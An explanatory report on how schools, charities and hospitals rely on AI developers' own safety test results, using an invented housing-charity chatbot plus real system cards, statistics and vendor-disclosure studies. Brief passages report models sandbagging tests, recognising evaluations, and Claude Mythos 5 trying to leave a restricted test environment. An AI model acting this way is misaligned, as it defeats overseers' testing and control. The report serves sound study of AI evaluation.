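# How non-expert organisations rely on AI developers' own safety test results

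## Who tests AI systems, who buys them and who passes the results on

A safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI system does, or could do, something harmful under stated conditions. The companies that train AI models run most of these tests themselves and publish some of the results when they release a model. Schools, charities, councils, clinics and small firms rely on those results when they decide whether to use an AI product. Many have no employee who could judge the design of a test or the statistics behind its main result. The people who decide often hear a sentence or two about safety from a colleague, who got it from the seller, who got it from the company that trained the model.

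The *developer* is the company that trains an AI model and runs the main safety tests on it. The *vendor* sells the product, and may be the developer or a firm building on the developer's model. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the product, and a *non-expert deployer* is one with nobody who could assess a safety test. The *relay* is the member of the deployer's staff who reads the vendor's material and reports on it. The *decision-makers* are the deployer's trustees, board, council or managers who approve the purchase. The people the system will talk to don't read any of these documents.

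### A housing charity and its chatbot

In this invented case, a housing charity with 40 staff wants a chatbot to answer its tenants' questions. A small vendor sells one that runs on a large developer's model. The vendor pays the developer for access and adds its own instructions. The developer has published the result of a safety test in which it sent the model 300 single messages about self-harm, all in English, and found no unsafe answers. The vendor has seen the result but not the messages. The charity's operations manager reads the vendor's material and tells the trustees, who must vote on whether to buy the chatbot, that the model "passed its safety tests".

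A tenant who writes to a landlord's chatbot about arrears or an eviction notice may be distressed, and may mention self-harm.

The developer knows by far the most about the test: which version of the model it used, what the 300 messages were, how it marked the answers and what else it tried. It knows nothing about the charity. It wants to release a model that sells, but it also has an engineering interest in finding faults. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* points out that in-house testing lets a company fix weaknesses before release. The vendor wants the contract. It knows the instructions and filters it added, but its knowledge of the underlying model is roughly limited to what the public can read.

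The operations manager knows the tenants and the phone queue, and presumably wants to shorten the queue. After weeks of looking for a product, even an honest manager is not neutral about it. The trustees want to do right by the tenants and to be able to defend their vote later, but everything they know about the test came through the manager. The tenants know what they would actually type into the system at night, which the developer's 300 messages are meant to represent, but nobody in the chain has to ask them.

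### What a safety evaluation involves

In the simplest kind of safety test, a tester sends a model messages that invite harmful answers, one at a time, and counts the acceptable replies. Anthropic, a large American developer, describes a typical example in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Anthropic sent harmful requests in 16 areas of its usage policy and in seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian), and reported the share of replies that did not help with the harm. It also sent harmless requests on sensitive subjects to measure how often the model wrongly refused.

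Testing a whole conversation takes more work. Anthropic's policy specialists describe an imaginary user's personality, aim and tactics. Another Claude model plays that user for several turns while the model under test replies, and Anthropic then grades the whole conversation against a marking scheme for that subject. Developers also use *red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to get round a model's safeguards with role-play, misleading instructions or repetition. Other evaluations, which have little to do with ordinary customers, measure whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

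Each of these tests applies to a particular *configuration*, meaning the exact model version, instructions, tools and filters the tester used. A developer usually tests several configurations and may well get different results from each.

Outsiders also do some of the testing, though less than the developers. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, that it ran most of the evaluations in-house, and it thanks a number of external testers for the rest. Gray Swan (2026), a firm that tests AI systems for developers and also publishes its own results, complains that much of the leading companies' evaluation data stays private. Gray Swan made this complaint while launching a public alternative, so it had something to promote, but the charity's vendor would be familiar with the problem.

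### Four documents that are easy to confuse

| Document | Who writes it | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model card | Developer | One trained model: version, intended uses, test results, known limits |
| System card | Developer | A model at release, with its safeguards, test results and the case for releasing it |
| Risk report | Developer | The overall risk from all of a developer's models, given its precautions |
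| Vendor fact sheet | Vendor | The product on sale: what it does, which model it uses, what the vendor claims for it |

The model card is the oldest of these. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) recounts that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as a short, standard description to accompany a trained model. System cards grew out of the complaint that a product contains much more than one model. Anthropic distinguishes system cards from risk reports. In the Opus 4.8 card, it explains that a Risk Report covers all its models at the time of publication and does not come out with every release, while a system card covers one new model and what that model changes. A reader may need both, because a system card can rely on a Risk Report, as when Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 refers to the previous month's Risk Report for the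 background to one of its judgements. A vendor fact sheet is a much simpler document, a few pages for customers, and may be the only one of the four that a relay opens.

In practice, developers use the labels inconsistently. Google published a 14-page model card for its Gemini 4 Argon model and put the detail in a separate 217-page safety and security report, according to the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. OpenAI published the results for its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) update as a website with dozens of sections, several on mental health, plus a PDF. Microsoft calls its version a Transparency Note. Meta has 22 system cards written for ordinary users, most of which explain how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues list several of these variants in *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) and expect the lack of a standard to confuse organisations that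 try to compare products.

The evaluation section of a model description may also be empty. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model descriptions on Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, by the research group tairc, reports that they found the evaluation and limitations sections were among the least often filled in.

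tairc also makes two points that bear directly on the charity. One is that a card is a disclosure and not a certificate: the developer writes it, chooses what goes in and, unless somebody else checks, vouches for its own work. Samadi makes much the same observation, and adds that business customers come to these documents looking for assurance, while researchers come to compare methods and journalists want something to cite. The other point is about what counts as the system. On tairc's definition, a system card should describe the assembled product that people will use, including its instructions, connected data, filters and arrangements for human help. The charity's chatbot is such a product. The developer's system card is about a different one, and the vendor may never have written a card for its own.

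### Why somebody has to summarise

The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, was 244 pages long, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*. The card for Claude Fable 5 followed twelve days later and was 319 pages long, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Opus card as revised on 3 June ends on page 246, and the Fable card as revised on 25 June ends on page 317, probably because of later edits. One developer therefore published well over 500 pages in under a fortnight, and reading the Fable card alone would take more than ten hours at two minutes a page.

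Most of those pages would be no use to a housing charity. The Fable card has 34 pages on the model's own welfare and more than 50 on its abilities, such as writing code and reading charts. The chapter closest to the trustees' concerns covers harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias in 17 pages. Pages 77 to 80 cover self-harm.

Even specialists skip parts of the developers' documents. thezvi, who reads each new card and writes about it at length, admits that he passed over various things in the 319-page card for Fable 5. He also had the older Opus 4.8 help him with the reading, because Fable 5's safeguards stopped it from discussing its own card. *Model Cards*, by a group called Free Systems, goes further and condenses the documents into a set of trading cards. An operations manager who reports to the trustees in one sentence is shortening the documents as nearly everyone does,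 only more drastically.

Developers also write summaries, and a relay with an hour to spare would sensibly start there, but these can contain errors too. The Fable card opens with a two-page executive summary, which originally gave the risk of the model acting against its developer's intentions as "low", while the body of the card gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June, sixteen days after publication. The error made the model look worse than Anthropic believed it to be and probably harmed nobody, but the company's own staff had written both passages and did not fix the mismatch before publication.

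Short official documents leave out the numbers. Google's 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon reports that the red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds", a phrase that thezvi did not find reassuring. Someone passing this result on could probably tell their board only that the model passed.

### Vendors who build on another company's model

Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, compare a model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to go anywhere. Many vendors buy the model and build the rest of the product. Bike4Mind, for example, uses models from several developers and keeps an archive of their model cards for reference. The archive is helpful to customers, but it can only give them the developers' published accounts of their own tests.

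Bike4Mind's archive also shows how little control such a firm has over the models it buys. Its page on the Fable 5 card, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, carries a notice that access to the model stopped on 12 June 2026, after a US government export-control directive. The card had been published three days before access stopped.

The self-harm results in the Fable 5 card show most clearly how much a vendor's own work matters to safety. Vendors normally reach a model through an *API*, a connection that lets their software send the model text and receive its reply. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before anything the user types. Anthropic's own chat service, claude.ai, has a system prompt that includes safety instructions. A vendor using the API gets the model without a system prompt and supplies its own.

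Anthropic tested Fable 5 both ways:

| Self-harm test | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single messages: harmless replies | 99.34% | 99.95% |
| Whole conversations: appropriate throughout | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |

On single messages, the model performs nearly the same with and without the claude.ai instructions. Over a whole conversation, the model without them went wrong in about two cases out of five. Its errors included suggesting clinically contested substitutes for self-harm and sometimes going along with a user's wish to avoid professional help. Opus 4.8 showed a smaller gap on the same conversation test, 61% against 85%. In July 2026 Anthropic again reported that the claude.ai instructions improved the handling of harmful requests, this time for Claude Opus 5.

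The executive summary lists "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm and adds that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with them. That is a fair summary for people who use claude.ai. But someone relaying these results within an organisation whose vendor uses the API could accurately report that the developer had found a problem and largely fixed it, and still be wrong about the product their organisation is considering. The advice they need is on page 80, where Anthropic encourages firms building on the API to add comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress.

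A conscientious vendor would have read page 80 and acted on it, but it could not have repeated Anthropic's test, because the section gives scores and describes typical failures without including the messages or the marking scheme. The charity's vendor can't repeat its developer's test of 300 messages for the same reason. It could still write its own messages in the languages the tenants speak and run them as full conversations through the finished chatbot. The trustees don't know whether it has done so, because the manager's sentence was about the model rather than the chatbot they are voting on.

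## What a safety test result does and does not say

The charity's trustees heard that the model "passed its safety tests", but the developer had found only that it gave no unsafe answers to 300 single messages. Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a safety evaluation is an experiment, and that readers should ask, as scientists do when they read a new paper, what the researchers actually measured and what claims that supports.

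Developers are fairly open about how much a safety result depends on the test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations published on 13 November, reduces a safety test to the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" Anthropic also concedes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests somebody built. Its *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) had already described many existing sets of tests as limited indicators of what a model can do or how safe it is.

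### The six parts of a result

A result like the developer's has six parts: the configuration, the test cases, the metric (what the tester counted), the number of trials, the grader (the person or program that marked the answers) and the date. If any of these changes, the same score means something different.

| Part | In the developer's test | A change that would matter to the charity |
| --- | --- | --- |
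| Configuration | The developer's model, without the vendor's additions | The vendor's instructions make the model chattier and less careful |
| Test cases | 300 single messages about self-harm, in English | A tenant brings up self-harm ten messages into a complaint about repairs |
| Metric | Unsafe answers | Answers that put a tenant in touch with someone who can help |
| Number of trials | 300 | The developer sends each message 20 times instead of once |
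| Grader | Unknown to the trustees | A program approves answers that a crisis counsellor would reject |
| Date | Unknown to the trustees | The developer updates the model after the test |

The claude.ai instructions made a large difference to how Claude Fable 5 handled self-harm, and other settings can matter as much. Cisco, which sells security products, tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with and without its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Users who switch the mode off face substantially different risks, and Cisco would like developers to publish the safety effects of such settings. A vendor might well switch reasoning off to make a chatbot faster or cheaper without the model's name changing.

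Careful testers say where their findings may not apply. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models through the API in 2025 and warned that many of its findings would not apply to ChatGPT, which can include further instructions and filters. OpenAI had also relaxed some of the API's filters for the exercise, so Anthropic tested a setup that ordinary customers did not have.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers seeking grants to study how AI affects its users, turns this into a rule that researchers should test the product they want to make claims about. Someone studying a consumer chatbot shouldn't test the API. By that rule, the charity has no test result for the chatbot it is considering buying. Testing the finished product is harder, though. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who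 studies AI evaluation, points out that testing a system rather than a model brings in more sources of variation.

The test cases also limit what the result shows. Anthropic's guidance for grant applicants mentions slang, coded terms, cultural norms and local crisis services, which affect both what people type and what a good answer looks like. A chatbot might give a distressed tenant the number of a crisis line in another country, and a grader in that country might not notice the mistake. Some messages are risky to answer even though they don't mention self-harm. Anthropic's November post gives the example of a user who asks for the appropriate dose of a drug, a harmless request to which a wrong answer could cause harm. A developer that collects 300 messages about self-harm may leave out requests like this.

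The date of a test result matters because models and results change. After releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered one of its published scores, for finding information on the web, from 86.81% to 86.57%. It had found 11 problems that the model solved in ways the testers had not intended, and when it ran them again, 8 of the answers were still correct. The correction is tiny and concerns ability rather than safety, but a vendor who had copied the first figure into a fact sheet would now be using an outdated number. Tests can also become less reliable over time because, as Business Standard explains in its account of the November post, their questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then do well by recognising them.

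A perfect score may also mean that the test was too easy. Anthropic's guidance lists this as a common fault of evaluations. When nearly every leading model gets nearly everything right, readers can no longer use the scores to tell the models apart.

### What 300 clean answers can rule out

Even if the developer's test used the right messages and a reliable grader, the number of messages limits what the developer can conclude.

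If a model's true failure rate is *p*, meaning that it gives unsafe answers to a fraction *p* of such messages, and each answer is independent of the rest, then the chance of seeing no unsafe answers in *n* messages is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A model that fails on one message in a hundred would therefore still get through the test with no unsafe answers about one time in twenty. By convention, statisticians use a 5% chance as the cutoff, so they say that such a result rules out failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence.

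For tests of other sizes, solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p* gives very nearly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*. It works whenever the tester found no failures and *n* isn't tiny.

Now suppose that the charity's tenants send the chatbot 2,000 messages a year that raise self-harm (the real number may be lower). A clean result leaves the following possible:

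| Messages tested, no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Unsafe answers in 2,000 messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 60 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

So the developer's clean result is compatible with up to 20 unsafe answers a year, though the true number may be zero. A trustee who hears that the developer found no unsafe answers will probably assume the number is much closer to zero than to 20, but the test alone can't justify that. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 different items for simple single-message tests and at least 100 for complex conversations. The developer's test is less than a third of the suggested size for its type.

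The calculation also assumes that the 300 messages were separate pieces of evidence. If the developer wrote 30 messages and reworded each one ten times, and the model treats rewordings alike, the test provides closer to 30 pieces of evidence than 300. The 1% ceiling then rises to about 10%, or 200 unsafe answers a year. More important for the charity, the 300 messages were not a sample of what tenants write, so the 1% ceiling applies to tenants only if they write like the testers.

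Small samples make comparisons between models unreliable too. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 answered appropriately on 100% of 600 election-related prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 99.8%. If the test ran each prompt once, the two models differ by one answer. The results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.5% for Opus and about 0.8% for Sonnet, so they are not a sound basis for choosing between the models.

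Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5 in self-harm conversations have wide margins of error, 14 and 6 points, which imply around 50 conversations if they are the usual 95% margins. Even so, the ranges with and without the claude.ai instructions don't come close to overlapping, so it is safe to conclude that the instructions helped. Without them, Fable 5 scored three points below the older Opus 4.8, but that difference is well inside the margin of error and gives a vendor no basis for claiming that either model is safer.

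Even when the failure rate is small, the chance of at least one failure grows as people keep using a system. If the rate is 2% per attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. At 1%, a rate that the developer's test can't rule out even though it found no failures, the chance is about 40%. Fifty attempts could come from ordinary use, such as one tenant typing something despairing every night for about seven weeks.

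That formula assumes that each attempt is independent. A model that always mishandles one message in fifty and always handles the other forty-nine safely would also score 98%, but a tenant who kept sending one of the forty-nine would never get an unsafe answer. Someone who rewords the message after each refusal may get an unsafe answer sooner than the formula predicts. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to send each message several times and publish more than the average score.

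### Whether the test measures safety

Statistics can't correct the result if the developer counted the wrong thing. Much of Anthropic's November post is about *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what its name claims.

Many safety tests count the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, which is easy to do. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's objection that a model that refused every question about suicide would do very well on such a test while failing everybody who needed help. Anthropic counts refusing someone in crisis as a failure in itself. If the charity's developer counted refusals as safe answers, a model that replied "I can't discuss that" to all 300 messages would have received the same perfect score as one that answered kindly and gave the number of a crisis line. The difference between those two models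 would presumably matter to the trustees.

Anthropic trains its models to engage with people rather than refuse outright. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes its work with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, on giving people in distress more nuanced answers than a flat refusal. Anthropic's guidance to researchers therefore asks them to measure both harmful answers and needless refusals. A model can improve on either measure simply by getting worse on the other. One of Anthropic's earlier cards has separate sections for the two measures, for ambiguous requests and for whole conversations, so "passed its safety tests" could refer to any or all of these.

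Outside testers sometimes measure things closer to what a charity would care about. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with messages from imaginary teenagers in distress. It gave the model credit for asking whether the teenager had talked to a parent, doctor or counsellor. It also noticed that Claude tended to take earlier signs of distress into account when a later question looked innocent.

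A test of single messages could not detect that last behaviour, because there are no earlier messages to remember. Anthropic argues for testing whole conversations because people deliberately draw harmful information out of a model step by step, so a model that responds safely to the first message may not do so by the fifth. In an example from the post, repeated by Business Standard, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative and gradually turns the conversation into a romance scam, though each question looks harmless on its own. Anthropic fails the whole conversation if the model gives one inappropriate reply.

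The figures for Fable 5 suggest that results on single messages are also a poor guide to how a model handles conversations with distressed people. Without the claude.ai instructions, the model failed on 0.66% of single messages. Anthropic found that 58% of simulated conversations had no failure. If each reply failed independently at the single-message rate, conversations would need about 82 replies for the share without a failure to fall that low, but the simulated users talked for only several turns. Stricter marking of the conversations may explain part of the gap, because "appropriate" is a higher standard than "harmless". Still, the later turns of a conversation with a distressed person are most likely a good deal harder for the model than an opening message, and the charity's developer tested only opening messages.

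Developers increasingly use another AI model to grade the answers in a safety test, because human graders are slow and expensive. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that these automated graders can miss harmful information and favour longer answers and models from their own developer. A grader may also pass an answer that contains dangerous information because it includes a warning. Anthropic recommends comparing automated grades with those of human experts and publishing how often they agree. In its guidance for grant applicants, Anthropic also objects to using a model to grade itself or related models.

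Two automated checkers can disagree quite a lot. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude reviews each conversation immediately after replying. On Fable 5, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, this self-check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Anthropic uses it to look for misuse among live customers, so the 78% figure does not directly measure how well anyone grades a self-harm test. But suppose the charity's developer had a grader that caught 78% of unsafe answers. A clean result on 300 messages would then leave open a failure rate as high as about 1.3% instead of 1%, or roughly 25 unsafe answers a year instead of 20. If the grader consistently missed one kind of unsafe answer, such as a dangerous suggestion with a warning attached,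 testing more messages would not reveal it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently. The clues can be artificial details in the test messages, such as a too-perfect scenario or an obstacle that serves only to prompt misbehaviour.

Developers take evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested) seriously, mainly because it weakens their evidence on more dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes one fear, that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release. Anthropic has tried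 to make its tests more realistic, for instance by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts, but it admits that its measures of awareness are imperfect.

The available measurements partly contradict the expectation that models behave better when they recognise a test, which would make their scores too flattering. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares the company's models in tests and in real use. Models that often reasoned about the test itself, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the tests made them look worse than they were. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising and thinks it depends partly on what a model believes the test is about. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still useful for ranking.

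*Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Claude Mythos 5 tried to leave a restricted test environment in 25.8% of Anthropic's trials, while the newest versions did so in only 0.6 to 1.6%. Other experiments suggested that Claude may obey such limits better when it believes the situation is real.

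Both findings concern AI agents, which carry out tasks and can break rules while doing so, and may not apply to a chatbot answering a frightened tenant. A blunt one-line message about self-harm probably resembles a test item more than a rambling complaint about damp and arrears does, and the model might treat the two differently. The trustees can't adjust the developer's score for this because they don't know whether it is too high or too low.

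### "No failure found", "below the threshold" and "safe for this use"

These three statements rest on different evidence, and one can be true while another is false, but people who pass on test results tend to treat them as equivalent.

"No failure was found" describes what happened in the test. How reassuring that is depends on whether the test would have caught a failure, and developers often can't show that it would have. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, makes this criticism of tests for hidden bad tendencies in the most capable models. Anthropic had concluded that its Claude Mythos Preview model probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Redwood replies that neither tests of a model's abilities nor exercises in which auditors look for a planted fault strongly support that sort of conclusion, and notes that Anthropic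 itself was only "moderately confident". Anthropic was honest about its uncertainty, but people often leave out such qualifications when they repeat a result.

A result "below the developer's threshold" also depends on how much failure or danger the developer decided to accept. If the charity's developer had set its limit at 2%, it could have found six unsafe answers in 300 and still announced that the model met its requirements. Someone told only that the model passed wouldn't know whether it had given six unsafe answers or none.

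Readers need to know where the threshold is and why it is there, and developers have often left this out. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued in June 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why they took their results to indicate safety, even when their models seemed to do worryingly well on tests of dangerous abilities. Google's statement in 2026 that Gemini 4 Argon met the "required launch thresholds" suggests that the practice continues. Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August Risk Report records updates to two of them since the previous report, so "below the threshold" in September may not mean what it meant in spring.

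The largest developers' most prominent verdicts are about catastrophes. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out precautions the company commits to take, defined a catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It placed bias, misinformation and toxic language under other areas of the company's safety work. The two thresholds that Anthropic updated in August concern the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons.

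Such tests can be hard to interpret even on their own subject. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research institute Epoch AI, concluded that the existing tests gave no strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, largely because the tests revealed so little either way. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in introducing stricter precautions. A developer may therefore put a model in a higher risk category because it can't rule out a danger, and that would be no reason for a housing charity to avoid the model.

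Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 reports a "very low" risk rating and poor results in conversations about self-harm. These findings don't contradict each other, because the rating covers the risk that the model might undermine the people in charge of it, while the poor results concern bad advice it gives to people in distress when it is trying to help. A manager who told the trustees that the developer rated the risk "very low" would be quoting the card correctly but not answering the charity's question.

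The trustees have to decide whether the chatbot is safe for this use, and no developer can tell them. The answer depends on the vendor's instructions and filters, how tenants write and in which languages, what happens when a tenant mentions suicide at two in the morning, and whether staff ever read the conversations. It also depends on what the charity expects the chatbot to do. Anthropic writes in its protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm that it does not intend Claude to provide diagnosis or therapy. A model that is mediocre at long conversations might be acceptable if the chatbot recognises a distressed message and promptly passes the tenant to a person, but a chatbot that keeps the tenant talking needs a much better model.

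The developer's clean result is relevant to the trustees' decision, since 300 failures would have ruled the chatbot out. But it only supports a claim about one model's answers to one set of English messages, with a failure rate that may be as high as 1%. The trustees probably took it to mean that the chatbot is safe for their tenants, although nobody has told them so.

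## How a vendor's own report can mislead

The charity's trustees believe the chatbot is safe for their tenants, and everyone who led them to believe this may have told the truth. Vendors can also mislead buyers less innocently. It helps buyers to know how they are being misled, because each way calls for a different question.

A *false* statement describes a result that nobody obtained. A *vague* statement is too loose for any result to contradict. A *selective* statement gives some results and omits others that would change the buyer's mind. A *true statement that invites a false inference* is accurate, but to base a decision on it the buyer has to make a further assumption that is wrong.

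The charity's vendor could write any of these:

| Kind | What the vendor might write | Why it would mislead the trustees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False | "Our chatbot gave no unsafe answers to 300 messages about self-harm." | The developer tested its own model. Nobody has sent those messages to the chatbot. |
| Vague | "Our chatbot runs on a rigorously tested model." | No test result could show that this is wrong. |
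| Selective | "The model gave no unsafe answers to 300 messages about self-harm." | The vendor has also tried full conversations and left out the ones that went badly. |
| True, but invites a false inference | "The model gave no unsafe answers to 300 messages about self-harm." | The trustees assume that the chatbot behaves like the model and that tenants write like testers. |

The same sentence appears twice because the difference lies in what the vendor knows and leaves out. A buyer can sort most statements by asking four questions in this order:

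1. What result would have made this statement untrue? If nobody can name one, the statement is vague, and there is no point in going on.
2. Do the tester's records agree with it? If they don't, it is false.
3. What else did the tester measure? If the missing results would change the decision, the statement is selective.
4. What else has to be true before this statement answers our question? If any of that is untrue, the statement invites a false inference.

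A statement can be selective and also invite a false inference. This doesn't depend on intent, since a careless vendor and a dishonest one may write the same words. The trustees can work through the first and last questions using only the vendor's document. The other two require records that only the vendor or the developer has, so a non-expert deployer is much better placed to spot a vague statement than a false one.

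### An error rate of one in 100,000

Even a very precise number can be vague. Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that drafts clinical summaries inside hospitals' electronic health records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 and a "critical" hallucination rate of less than 0.001%, which is the same number. A hallucination is an output that is incorrect or misleading. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, and Pieces had recently announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries.

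The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that the state found the advertised rate "likely inaccurate" and alleged that the company's claims "may have violated" its deceptive trade practices law. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed either to explain clearly and conspicuously what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them.

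The agreement runs for five years, though the attorney general can end it after one if the company asks. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) describes allegations of false and misleading statements, which is stronger language than the state's finding of "likely inaccurate". A hospital manager who had read only the release would have thought worse of Pieces than the finding supports.

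The settlement did not determine whether Pieces's severe error rate of "1 in 100,000" was false. But a buyer could have seen without any records that the rate was vague, because it had no unit. A rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would mean 54 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries if it was per summary, but 1,080 if it was per sentence and each summary had 20 sentences. The buyer would also need to know what Pieces counted as severe and who counted the errors.

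The size of the test matters too. By the rule of three, a tester who wants to support a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 has to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes a summary, that is 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one reviewer. A company could use software to check the summaries, but then the rate is only as reliable as the software. Any hospital manager could ask the vendor how many summaries were checked and who checked them.

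Texas lets Pieces keep advertising a rate as long as it explains what the rate means. That remedy fits a vague claim better than a false one.

### What vendors write on a standard form

Some public bodies try to avoid relying on sales language by asking every vendor the same questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments formed in 2023 that now has more than 600 member organisations, publishes a form called the AI FactSheet, with 23 open questions on subjects such as training data, performance and the product's limits. Vendors generally have to fill one in to join the coalition or sell to its members, and the coalition keeps the completed forms in a searchable public registry. Its reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, and leave each government to judge the answers.

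In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Two researchers separately scored every form on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, and then settled their disagreements. The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, but not whether it was true.

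Vendors did best at explaining what their products are for, where 16 of the 39 forms got the top score. No form got the top score for performance. In 21 of the 39, the vendor gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 forms named a measure, such as accuracy or the share of words the software transcribes wrongly, without giving a number.

The vendors who gave numbers tended not to describe the data behind them, or called it "internal" or "proprietary". One claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". None reported a result on a public set of test cases, so outsiders could not repeat a test or compare two products on the same one. The forms also scored poorly on training data, with 22 receiving the lowest score. On the question about responsible AI, many vendors left fields blank, gave broken links or wrote that the work was still in progress.

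Some of the answers were vague, such as "high accuracy". Others were specific but didn't address the question. When asked about performance, one vendor reported that its product cut the time needed to write a report by 70 to 90%. That may well be true and useful to a busy council, but it doesn't measure the quality of the reports. A more candid vendor gave its chatbot's precision as 79.5% against a target of 90%. That answer scored two out of three because the vendor didn't explain how it had measured precision.

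The charity's vendor would also score two on this scale for reporting only that the developer's model gave no unsafe answers to 300 messages. It would have disclosed more about performance than over half of the vendors in the study, but the trustees would still have no test result for the chatbot itself.

#### Why vendors hold back

The vendors gave Kuehnert and colleagues several reasons. They regard their methods, including the instructions they write for a model, as their advantage over competitors. They also expect anything they send to a government to become public under freedom-of-information law. One said that a form "could get right into your competitor's hands". Many vendors also build on another company's model, so they can't describe training data they have never seen. Several suggested that the coalition offer ready-made answers for the most widely used models.

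These reasons justify some of the gaps. A vendor that keeps its instructions secret is protecting something of value, and one that builds on GPT-4 can't describe how OpenAI trained it. But a vendor can publish the share of answers its product gets right without revealing how the product works. It can also test its finished product even if it knows little about the underlying model. A vendor that published a mediocre score would lose sales, because buyers would learn something useful from it.

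Buyers also contributed to the problem. The researchers heard from a city finance specialist who didn't care how the AI works, only how it solves the problem. Vendors and agencies both acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers. Many agencies therefore look for familiar certificates such as SOC 2 or ISO standards, which cover a company's general practices. Buyers can easily read too much into these, because a company with excellent security may still have a chatbot that gives terrible advice.

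Kuehnert and colleagues argue that a form works best as the start of a conversation. They don't conclude that the forms fail or that vendors act in bad faith. One vendor, for example, wrote that it manages bias through a mandatory human review. This is weak evidence, but the agency can then ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. A privacy specialist at one agency recalled a vendor that answered as well as it could because it trusted the agency not to use an imperfect answer against it. The researchers recommend that the coalition not certify products on the forms alone, and that governments add audits, trials or tests of their own.

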